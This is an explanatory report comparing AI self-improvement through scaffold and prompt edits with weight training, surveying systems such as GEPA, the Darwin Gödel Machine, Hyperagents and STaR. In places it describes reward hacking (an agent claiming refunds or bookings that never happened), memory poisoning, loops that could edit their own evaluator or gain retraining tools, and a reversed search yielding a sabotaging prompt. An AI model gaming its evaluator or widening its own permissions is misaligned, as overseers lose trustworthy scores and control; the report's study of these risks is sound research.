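# Self-improvement through scaffolds and through weights: how far each can change an AI system, and how predictably

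## The two kinds of change, and what "predictable" means

An AI system improves itself when it changes its own workings and performs better afterwards. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965, long before any system could try it, described a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea's strictest form, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. This program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward.

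Today's self-improving systems make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score went up. They don't prove beforehand what the change will do, so its effect isn't guaranteed. How much anyone can know about the effect beforehand, or at least afterwards, depends partly on whether the system is changing the language model at its centre or the software around that model.

### The model and what surrounds it

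A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, a list of learned numbers that runs to billions in large models, determine how it turns text into probabilities. Training sets the weights. Once training stops, using the model does not change them, so the same input keeps producing the same probabilities, although the answers vary because each token is drawn at random.

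Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that a model by itself answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a command, but other software has to run the command. The scaffold is that software, together with the instructions and stored notes that go into the model's input. In a coding agent, the scaffold includes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), descriptions of the tools for reading and editing files, the code that executes a command and pastes the result back into the model's input, a rule for when to stop, and perhaps a folder of notes that persists from one day to the next.

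The terminology is unsettled. Many 2026 papers use "harness" for all of this, as Weng does. Hugging Face prefers to reserve "harness" for the execution loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats, but acknowledges that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" covers everything except the model. Ren and colleagues use "scaffold" for the whole, as this report does from here on.

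An agent is a model plus a scaffold, and its behaviour comes from both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the two working together. A score alone therefore cannot show which of them is responsible for the result.

### How an improvement loop runs

Suppose a company runs an agent that answers refund requests, and the agent passes 60 of 100 test cases. A proposer, often itself a language model, reads the records of the 40 failures, finds that in many of them the agent never looked up the order date, and drafts a new line for the prompt telling the agent to look up the date first. An evaluator runs the 100 cases again with the new line, and the agent passes 66. The system then applies a rule for keeping changes, which compares the two scores, and adopts the line. The loop repeats with the improved agent. Each complete attempt at a case,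 from the request to the final answer, is one rollout.

Loops that change weights have the same structure, except that nobody drafts the change. The system produces many rollouts, the evaluator scores them, and a training program calculates the small change to each weight that would make high-scoring outputs more probable. It computes an error L(θ) for the current weights θ and replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. It repeats this step many times. The result is a new set of numbers, perhaps billions of them. Anyone can compare them with the old ones, but the differences give no hint of what the agent will now do about refunds.

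Such loops vary in how far the system improves itself, because the proposer may be the model being improved or a stronger one. SIA, a 2026 system that can update both scaffold and weights, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to direct changes to an agent running on the much weaker gpt-oss-120b. Weng finds SIA's results hard to interpret, partly because the proposer was the stronger model. Some of the gain may be the stronger model's knowledge passing into the weaker agent.

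The rule for keeping changes also has to account for luck. Anthropic's guide recommends several trials per task because results vary between runs. It calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial will succeed in all of three trials only about 42% of the time. It suggests 20 to 50 tasks as a good first test set because early changes tend to have large effects, but a set of that size can mislead when effects are small. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and an edit doesn't change that chance. If both versions run once, the edited one will still score higher about 46% of the time, so a rule that keeps whichever version scores higher would adopt nearly half of such edits. One loop that Weng describes has a stricter rule, which keeps an edit only if the score doesn't fall on either the tasks that prompted the edit or a separate, held-out set.

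Running more trials averages out luck but not mistakes in the evaluator. Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score by exploiting its mistakes instead of doing the task better. If the refund evaluator only searches each answer for the words "refund issued", the loop may well settle on a prompt that makes the agent write those words whether or not any money moves. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that can announce a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a sound evaluator checks the database. Weng expects the form of the hack to depend on the signal, with a loop scored by unit tests overfitting to those tests and one scored by a judging model learning tricks that work on that particular judge. Evaluators can also fail good solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy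 that, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better than the expected answer. A loop optimizing for that test would have steered the agent away from the better solution. Both kinds of error can mislead a loop whether it edits prompts or weights.

### The pair and its two updates

Ren and colleagues put the whole arrangement into a compact notation. An agent at time t is a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ stands for the model's weights and Σₜ for the scaffold. The scaffold in turn has four parts:

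Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here p stands for the prompts, m for the memory and the rules for writing to it and retrieving from it, T for the tools and the conventions for calling them, and g for the remaining control logic, such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints. Xₜ is separate from these and represents the temporary state of a run, including the conversation so far, unfinished plans and intermediate results. θ and Σ together determine the agent's behaviour, which is a probability distribution over its next action given Xₜ.

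Self-improvement is then a lasting update that the agent's own activity brings about. The agent runs; the run yields a signal, which may be a score, a critique, a record of failures or a drafted edit; and an update rule U applies the signal to one half of the pair while the other half stays put:

- Weight level: θₜ₊₁ = U(θ₁, …, θₜ; signal), with Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ
- Scaffold level: Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ; signal), with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

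Changes to X do not count, because the agent discards X when the task ends. The rule takes the full history as an argument so that the system can return to an earlier version of its weights or its scaffold. A saved copy of the old weights restores the old model exactly, which qualifies the survey's description of scaffold edits as the more reversible kind. Scaffolds do have the advantage that an engineer can undo one edit and keep the others, for example by deleting one line of a prompt, whereas no comparable operation removes a single thing a model learned in training.

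The agent also plays a different role in each update. In a weight update it supplies material for an outside optimisation procedure, which changes the weights, while in a scaffold update it makes the change itself by editing the file that holds its instructions. A scaffold update can also give the agent new actions by adding a tool, whereas training the weights usually changes only how likely the agent is to take each action in a fixed set. Ren and colleagues conclude that scaffold updates fall outside the standard theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which takes the set of possible actions as given.

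### Where the line between the levels runs

Several arrangements in actual use are hard to fit into the notation. A workable test is to give the model exactly the same input before and after the change. If it produces the same next-token probabilities, the model is frozen and the change is in the scaffold. An edited text prompt is the easy case because it changes the input but not the function that turns inputs into probabilities.

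A soft prompt is harder to classify. Before a language model processes text, it looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A written prompt can only pick rows from that table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed this restriction by adding a few extra vectors to the model's input and letting training set their numbers freely, while all the model's weights stayed frozen. In models with billions of weights, this worked as well as training the whole model. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient training, reports that the two methods become equal at around 10 billion weights, and that one 11-billion-weight model did equally well with 5 such vectors or 150. For a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token, five vectors contain only 10,240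 numbers, by the count in *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024).

By the test, a soft prompt belongs to the scaffold, because its vectors are input to an unchanged model. Yet it lacks the features that Ren and colleagues attribute to scaffold edits, which they describe as discrete artefacts that stay open to inspection and that a system typically updates by search or rewriting, without gradient descent. A soft prompt is continuous and produced by gradient descent, and researchers still disagree about how hard it is to inspect. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* reports that the words nearest to the trained vectors form meaningful clusters, which suggests that one could read a soft prompt by looking up its neighbours. But those words can be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found soft prompts that performed within 2% of the best ones of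 the same size while their nearest words spelled out an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task. Such prompts were easier to find with larger models.

Both findings can be true, because training may tend to end up near related words even though nothing forces it to. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had more success by drawing a description out of the model while it processes the vectors. Their descriptions became more faithful as the soft prompts got better at the task, but the paper claims only that the method often works. Freezing the model therefore does not make a change readable.

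A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, also leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small set of new ones. For a chosen weight matrix W, training learns two thin matrices B and A, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while thin matrices of width 8 together hold 32,768. Deleting the adapter restores the original model, but while it is attached the same input gives different probabilities, so adding it counts as a weight change. Ren and colleagues likewise list among weight updates a method in which an agent detects cases it is unsure about, generates training examples for them and trains a LoRA adapter on those examples.

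A memory file that grows as the agent works doesn't change θ, but it can be unclear whether it changes anything more than temporary state. Notes that disappear when the conversation ends are part of X, while a file that the scaffold loads again next week is part of m. Adding to that file is a lasting scaffold change, even if the rules for writing and retrieving notes stay fixed. Often no evaluator checks the additions, so a note stays whether it records a customer's time zone or a false belief about refund policy. A note phrased as an instruction acts as a prompt edit. Ren and colleagues count memory poisoning, in which bad entries corrupt the agent's behaviour, among the failures specific to scaffold updates.

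They also note that while a model processes a long input, it stores intermediate results that work mathematically like temporary changes to its weights, so learning from context resembles a brief bout of training. The two kinds of change remain distinct despite this resemblance, because clearing the context returns the model to its earlier state.

An agent can switch to a newer model by changing one line of configuration. This is about the smallest scaffold edit possible, but it fails the test because the θ in the agent's pair is now different, even though neither model's weights have changed. Hugging Face observe that a better model in the same scaffold changes what the user gets. The loop contributes little to that gain beyond choosing a good model. The same caution applies to sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent calls, each with its own model. The scaffold can bring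 in a stronger model for the difficult part while the main model stays frozen, so a claim that the model stayed frozen has to cover every model in the system.

The last case is an agent that calls a fine-tuning service, a provider that trains a model further on data the customer sends. The agent makes the request through an ordinary tool, receives a modified model and sends its later calls to that model instead of the original, which is unchanged. Ren and colleagues allow for this case, in that some of an agent's skills edit the scaffold and others trigger an update of the weights. The request is a scaffold action, but the improvement is weight-level because it comes from a change to the weights.

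Some systems change both the scaffold and the weights by design. In SIA, one component looks at recent rollouts and decides whether to change the scaffold or the weights next. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evolves the weights, the scaffold and the task solutions together. For such systems, whether the model is frozen can be answered only for a given step.

These cases show that whether a model stays frozen depends partly on permissions. It stays frozen only while the scaffold contains no tool that can retrain or replace it, and a loop that is allowed to add tools may add one. Weng argues on similar grounds that permission controls should sit outside anything the loop can edit.

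### Bounded, forecastable, readable

People who call one kind of self-improvement more predictable than the other may mean any of three things. A change is bounded if someone can state, before the loop runs, limits that the outcome will not cross. It is forecastable if someone can estimate the outcome before the run, such as the new score or how often the agent will refuse a request, accurately enough to be useful. It is readable if someone can tell what the system now does differently by inspecting the change itself. Testing the changed system is a separate activity, and it is possible for changes to both scaffolds and weights.

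Some bounds limit an agent's behaviour much more than others. A rule that the loop may rewrite only a 200-word prompt limits the edit but hardly limits the behaviour, since 200 words are enough to tell an agent to delete a customer's files. Removing every tool that can delete files limits the behaviour directly.

A single line in a prompt shows how much the three can differ. In April 2026, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, a rather verbose model, in its coding agent Claude Code. Engineers added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the line went live on April 16. While investigating user complaints, engineers then removed lines from the prompt to measure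 the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the added line for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The engineers removed the line on April 20.

That instruction is clear, yet nobody forecast that it would reduce coding quality. The harm was limited, since customers who reach the models through the company's programming interface, without Claude Code's prompt, were unaffected. The drop was also modest, at 3% on one evaluation. People wrote this line, but an improvement loop that rewrites prompts produces the same sort of edit, and an evaluator no broader than the company's first round of tests would have accepted this one.

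Whether a change is readable also depends on the reader. In March, Anthropic changed the code that clears old reasoning from idle sessions, and a bug made the code clear it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code and its surrounding context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

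An unforeseen effect can be far worse than a few points on a test. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted, after a software update on the evening of July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI attributed the behaviour to a few plain sentences in the bot's instructions. One told it to reply "just like a human", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI identified these sentences by removing instructions and observing what changed. Nobody may have considered them beforehand, since they took effect through a change to old code, but the sentence about tone looks harmless enough to a reader who doesn't know what followed.

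Soft prompts nearly reverse the pattern. Their size is known in advance (10,240 numbers in the example above), and published results give at least a rough idea of the score to expect from a large enough model. But it is still hard to tell from the finished numbers what they make the model do.

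## How a system rewrites its own prompts and scaffold

An improvement loop built around a frozen model can be allowed to change as little as one sentence of a prompt or as much as the whole program that calls the model. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes such a method by its search space (every agent the loop could produce), its search algorithm (how the loop picks what to try next) and its evaluation function (how it scores what it tried). The search space matters most for ruling out changes beforehand. For example, a loop that writes Python could give an agent a new tool for deleting files, which a loop limited to rewriting prompts could not do.

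### Evolving the prompt, and the prompt that rewrites it

Automatic Prompt Engineer, an early system for rewriting prompts, stopped improving after about three rounds. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (*Promptbreeder*, 2023) attributed this partly to a loss of variety among its prompts, and built an evolutionary algorithm that maintains many different prompts at once.

Each member of Promptbreeder's population has two task prompts, which the model receives one after the other when it answers a question, and one mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite a task prompt. If P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt and + means joining two texts, the rewritten task prompt is

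P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation prompt changes in the same way, under a further instruction H that asks the model to summarize and improve it:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The proposer is the language model itself. The evaluator counts correct answers on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. The program then pairs up the 50 members of the population, compares the scores in each pair and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It never scores a mutation prompt directly, so a mutation prompt spreads when the task prompts attached to it win. A run lasts 20 to 30 generations.

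For each rewrite, the program picks one of nine operators at random. One ignores the existing prompts and asks the model for hints about the problem, and another shows it a correct solution and asks what the instruction must have been. None shows it a wrong answer. When Fernando and colleagues tried listing the current prompts with their scores, the model mostly copied entries from the list, so they left the scores out. Because the model sees neither wrong answers nor scores, improvement depends mainly on testing many prompts and keeping the better ones. A run needs 100,000 to 150,000 answered questions if the program rescores every member of the population in each generation.

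With Google's PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 60.5% for Plan-and-Solve, a strong hand-written method. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Although it is plain text, reading it doesn't show what the model now does differently, so in that sense it is hardly more readable than a soft prompt. Other runs produced long, specific instructions. For detecting hate speech, Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction.

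### Compiling a program of prompts

Many applications call a model several times, feeding the output of one call into the next, so a change to one prompt can disrupt the calls after it. In *DSPy* (2023), the developer declares the inputs and outputs of each call instead of writing its prompt. For example, a call might take a question and a summary and return a search query. A compiler then generates the prompts and adjusts them to improve the program's quality or reduce its cost.

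The compiler mainly varies the wording of each instruction and the worked examples that go with it. With ten candidate instructions and ten sets of examples for each call, a program of three calls has a million versions (100 × 100 × 100), so the compiler can only test a sample. The developer supplies the evaluator, a measure for scoring each version, and the compiler returns the best version it found. *DSPy* reports that simple declared programs outperformed systems with hand-written prompts and made it practical to use much smaller models.

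MIPROv2, a later optimizer, searches over instructions and examples together. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIPROv2 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 58.7. When it varied only the instructions, the score reached 57.1, so the examples added 1.6 points.

### Learning from the record of a failure

Agrawal and colleagues proposed GEPA and used MIPROv2 as one of its baselines. They observe that a rollout leaves a plain-language record containing the model's reasoning, its tool calls and often a message from the evaluator, such as a compiler error, that explains the score. An optimizer that receives only the score cannot use that explanation. GEPA gives the whole record to a language model and asks it to rewrite the prompt.

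An invented task shows how one cycle runs. Suppose a shop uses a model to tell customers the last day on which they can return an item. The first prompt reads:

> Customers may return an item within 30 days. Read the email and give the last day for a return.

GEPA splits the training examples into a set to learn from and a set for scoring. It draws three emails from the first set and runs the prompt on them. The model gets one right. One of the failures leaves this trace:

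| Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|
| Email | I ordered the lamp on 8 March and it came on the 12th. How long have I got to send it back? |
| Reasoning | The customer has 30 days. 8 March plus 30 days is 7 April. |
| Answer | 7 April |
| Score | 0 |
| Evaluator's comment | The right answer is 11 April, because the 30 days run from delivery. |

In the other failure, the customer mentioned only the order date and the model counted from that, when it should have asked when the item arrived. GEPA passes the prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments to the reflecting model, which writes a new version:

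> Customers may return an item within 30 days of delivery. Find the delivery date in the email and count from that day, not from the order date. If the email gives no delivery date, ask for it.

GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three emails, and the model gets all three right. Since the score went up, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool of candidates and tests it on the scoring set, which has five emails in this example. The pool already contains the first prompt and one from an earlier cycle that tells the model to show its arithmetic.

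| Prompt | Email A | Email B | Email C | Email D | Email E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| Show the arithmetic | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| Count from delivery | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | 4 |

Email D comes from a customer who bought the item in the shop and took it home. The first prompt happens to give the right answer, but the new one makes the model ask for a delivery date that doesn't exist. A loop that kept only the best prompt would discard the first one. GEPA instead finds every prompt with the best score on at least one email, then drops any that another prompt dominates, meaning the other scores at least as high on every email and higher on at least one. The remaining prompts are called the Pareto set. The arithmetic prompt drops out because the first prompt dominates it. The first prompt has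 the best score, alone or tied, on two emails and the new prompt on four, so GEPA picks the first as its next starting point with probability one third and the new one with probability two thirds.

If the next cycle starts from the new prompt and draws an email about a shop purchase, the reflecting model may add a line for that case. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the scoring set. The cycle above used eleven rollouts: three before the rewrite, three after it and five for scoring. In the real experiments, GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates.

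Real prompts grow much longer than this one. In a question-answering system that searches twice, the prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

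Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. On Qwen3 8B, it also beat a reinforcement-learning baseline on most of the tasks, and it used about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per benchmark. The gains ranged from 20 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering task, to less than 2 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

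The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite mattered as much as the rewriting. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average with Qwen3 8B, but only 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues made it always start from the best prompt so far. On IFBench, that greedy version ended at 30.4, below the original prompt's 36.9, although it had accepted only rewrites that raised the score on its own training examples. The effect of merging prompts from different branches of the search was just as hard to predict. Under the same settings, merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about a point and lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two.

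### Writing the whole agent in code

GEPA edits the prompts inside a program but can't add a step to it. Meta Agent Search, a method from Hu and colleagues, can add steps because its proposer, GPT-4, writes the agent as Python code. GPT-4 is given a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting a prompt, and writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. That function may call the model once or many times, give the calls different roles, or use one call to criticise another's output.

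In each iteration, GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, turns it into code and checks twice that the design is new. The evaluator then runs the agent on validation tasks, using GPT-3.5 as the agent's model. If the code crashes, GPT-4 can try to repair it up to five times. The agent then enters the archive whatever its score, so selection happens only when GPT-4 chooses which agents to build on and when the researchers pick the best ones at the end.

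Keeping weak designs proved useful. In a run on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, the best agent used an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12. None of those ideas had scored well when it first appeared.

After 30 iterations, the best agents scored 79.4 on a reading-comprehension benchmark, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On maths problems in several languages, they scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0%. A method that optimized only the prompt reached 69.1 and 30.6%, so being able to rearrange the calls helped most in maths. On graduate-level science questions the gain was 3 points, about the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary science knowledge, which better-organized calls would not supply. As with SIA, part of the gain may come from the stronger proposer.

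Later work gives the proposer more information. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, which extends this kind of search to scaffold code and bases its proposals on the source code, scores and execution records of earlier versions.

### Agents that edit their own source

In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 improves other agents while the program that directs it stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent, a Python program around a frozen model, that can also edit its own source code. It tests its changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof that they are improvements, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine did.

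The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, an outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature, then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own source code. This produces a child, which the evaluator tests on ten benchmark tasks, then on more if it does well. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent.

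Selection happens when the outer program chooses parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up with the same first author, spell out a closely similar rule. An agent with score α and n working children receives the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α_mid is the average score of the three best agents so far. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. Suppose α_mid is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.40 and already has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while an agent that scores only 0.20 and has none gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen, and no agent's chance ever falls to zero.

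Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bug reports from Python projects. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. For Polyglot, Claude edited the agent's code and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks. The agents had added finer editing tools to their own code, along with ways to manage long inputs and a step that reviews several attempts against one another.

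Other groups have varied the design. Ren and colleagues list Gödel Agent, which patches its own code while running; the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by all its descendants; and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at benchmark tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for programming tasks. It would fail for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems would not make it better at editing its own code. The agent also could not change the hand-written procedure that turned the logs into an instruction about what to improve next.

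Hyperagents removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the code. The first meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It can therefore change how the system makes new versions of itself, and those versions can inherit the change. In one run, the system added a class to log every generation's score, and a memory file to store its conclusions. According to one note in that file, the latest paper-reviewing agent accepted 94% of papers because an earlier change had over-corrected. The next entry sets stricter criteria for rejection.

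With the same model settings as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot, from 8.4% to 26.7%. The larger claims concern other fields. The median result of five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.71 in predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and from 0.06 to 0.37 in designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The paper-prediction figures exaggerate the progress, because the initial agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. With only two possible answers, even guesses in the right format would have scored far higher. A fairer comparison is an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.63.

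To test whether letting a system edit its own editing procedure helps, Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents with the initial meta agent fixed. This version scored 0.0 on the paper tasks and 0.21 on the robot tasks. But a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose fixed procedure people had rewritten for these two fields scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the difference between it and full hyperagents was not statistically significant. Self-editing seems to have helped about as much as human customization did.

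The researchers also transferred meta agents from these runs to a new task, improving a program that grades olympiad maths solutions. With their own code locked, the transferred meta agents produced a gain of 0.63 in 50 iterations, compared with 0.0 for the initial meta agent. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so the test partly measured whether a meta agent could fix the format. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents that began from scratch reached 0.61 and transferred ones reached 0.64. The difference was not significant, which suggests that the transfer mainly saved time.

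### Small edits and regression tests

A different group, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, returned to a narrower search space in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The system's loop can edit one definition file with marked places for instructions, tools, sub-agents and limits on a run. The frozen model that does the tasks also proposes the edits, working in its current scaffold, so the system can't draw on a stronger model's knowledge.

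Each round begins with the agent's failures on a set of held-in tasks. The system labels every failure with what the evaluator rejected, what the agent did, and how much that behaviour contributed to the rejection. It then groups failures whose labels match exactly. If one run times out because of a huge download and another because the agent kept retrying a broken command, the two failures go into separate groups, since they need different fixes.

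The model then drafts several edits, each of which targets a single type of failure and changes only the part of the file needed to address it. For each edit, the model must record the expected effect and what the edit might break. *Trace-to-Architecture* mentions two other systems, Agentic Harness Engineering and HarnessX, that record expected effects and check them against what happened.

The last step is a regression test, a check that nothing which used to work has stopped working. Let Δ_in be the change in the number of passes on the held-in tasks and Δ_ho the change on a held-out set whose failures the proposer never sees. The system accepts an edit only if

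Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

It merges the edits that pass and starts the next round from the result. This is the stricter rule that Weng describes, and it reduces the role of luck. With two sets of 50 tasks like those in the earlier example, it would adopt a useless edit about 29% of the time, compared with 46% for the simpler rule. That rate is still high, and drafting several edits per round makes it more likely that a useless edit will pass. Zhang and colleagues ran each task twice to reduce noise in the scores.

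They tested the method with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified, and AppWorld (the agent operates several simulated apps). The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 18.0 → 36.7 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
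| AppWorld | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Scores on the held-out tasks also rose in all nine cases. Those tasks helped decide which edits were kept, so the rises are weaker evidence than they would be on tasks not used for selection. The smallest rise, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, was from 32 to 33 successes in 66 attempts (48.5% to 50.0%). The gain of 36.7 points on held-out AppWorld tasks is far too large for this selection to explain.

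The accepted edits are short and specific. For MiniMax M2.5, one tells the agent to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible, and another tells it after 50 tool messages to stop repeating a failed approach. Qwen3.5 tended to damage its own work after an error. In one rollout it wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it and finally deleted it. The loop added a message that appears after a failed tool call and tells the agent to create any missing file immediately. On the same task, the edited agent rebuilt the script and left it in place.

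*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many systems of this kind have checks before stopping and ways to break out of loops. It also reports that plain prohibitions, such as a ban on editing unrelated files, work better than step-by-step procedures, which make an agent rigid when a task doesn't fit the template.

### What people still fix

In all of these systems, people choose the tasks and the evaluator. The model's weights stay frozen, except in DSPy, whose compiler can also fine-tune them. Most designs keep other parts fixed as well.

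| System | What the loop can edit | What else people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task prompts and mutation prompts | The number and order of prompts, the nine operators |
| DSPy | Instructions and examples, optionally the weights | The declared inputs and outputs, the tools |
| GEPA | The prompts in a program | The order of calls, the tools, the selection rule |
| Meta Agent Search | The function that answers a task | The meta agent and its framework |
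| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's source | The choice of parents, the step that writes instructions |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | The choice of parents, in the main experiments |
| Self-Harness | Marked places in one file | The grouping of failures, the acceptance rule |

A system that could edit its own evaluator could raise its score by making the test easier. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues prevented the system from editing its evaluation, for stability and safety, though they consider this a limit on self-improvement and suggest relaxing it in future work. They have already tried letting the system rewrite its rule for choosing parent agents, with preliminary results. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, which they note stops an agent from learning the test answers but doesn't stop it from reward hacking by gaming the training score.

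The evaluator sets the direction of the search so completely that when Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths while still describing the task correctly. The prompt it found mixes trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with the usual instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the number. Few people reading that prompt would have expected it to do more than slightly distract the model.

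Keeping the tasks and the evaluator fixed controls which changes survive, but it does not limit what the surviving agent can do on other tasks. If a loop is allowed to write any Python program, firm limits have to come from the environment where the program runs. In the Hyperagents experiments, programs ran in a container with a restricted workspace, time and memory caps, and no general internet access.

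## How a system changes its own weights or training procedure

The loops described so far change the text and code around the model but not its weights. A system can also change the weights by training the model on its own answers, reinforcing outputs that an automatic test scores highly, or editing the program that does the training.

### Training on answers that turned out right

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented *STaR*, which they believed to be the first method by which a language model repeatedly uses its own writing to improve itself. They started with the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of written reasoning that leads to an answer. GPT-J reads the examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and a training run fine-tunes GPT-J on the rest.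 The new model answers the questions again, and its correct attempts become the training set for the next round.

Each training run restarts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so one round influences the next only through the text its model wrote, which anyone can read.

This loop stalls by itself because the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the right option is "grocery cart". If the model chooses another option, the program marks the right one in the prompt and prompts the model for reasoning that leads to it. The program then removes the hint and adds the reasoning to the training set as if the model had produced it without help.

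On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, the trained GPT-J scored 72.5%, compared with 36.6% when given only worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. However, the filter checks only the final answer. Each question has five options, so a blind guess passes one time in five, and whatever reasoning came with it goes into the training set.

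### A model that writes its own training data

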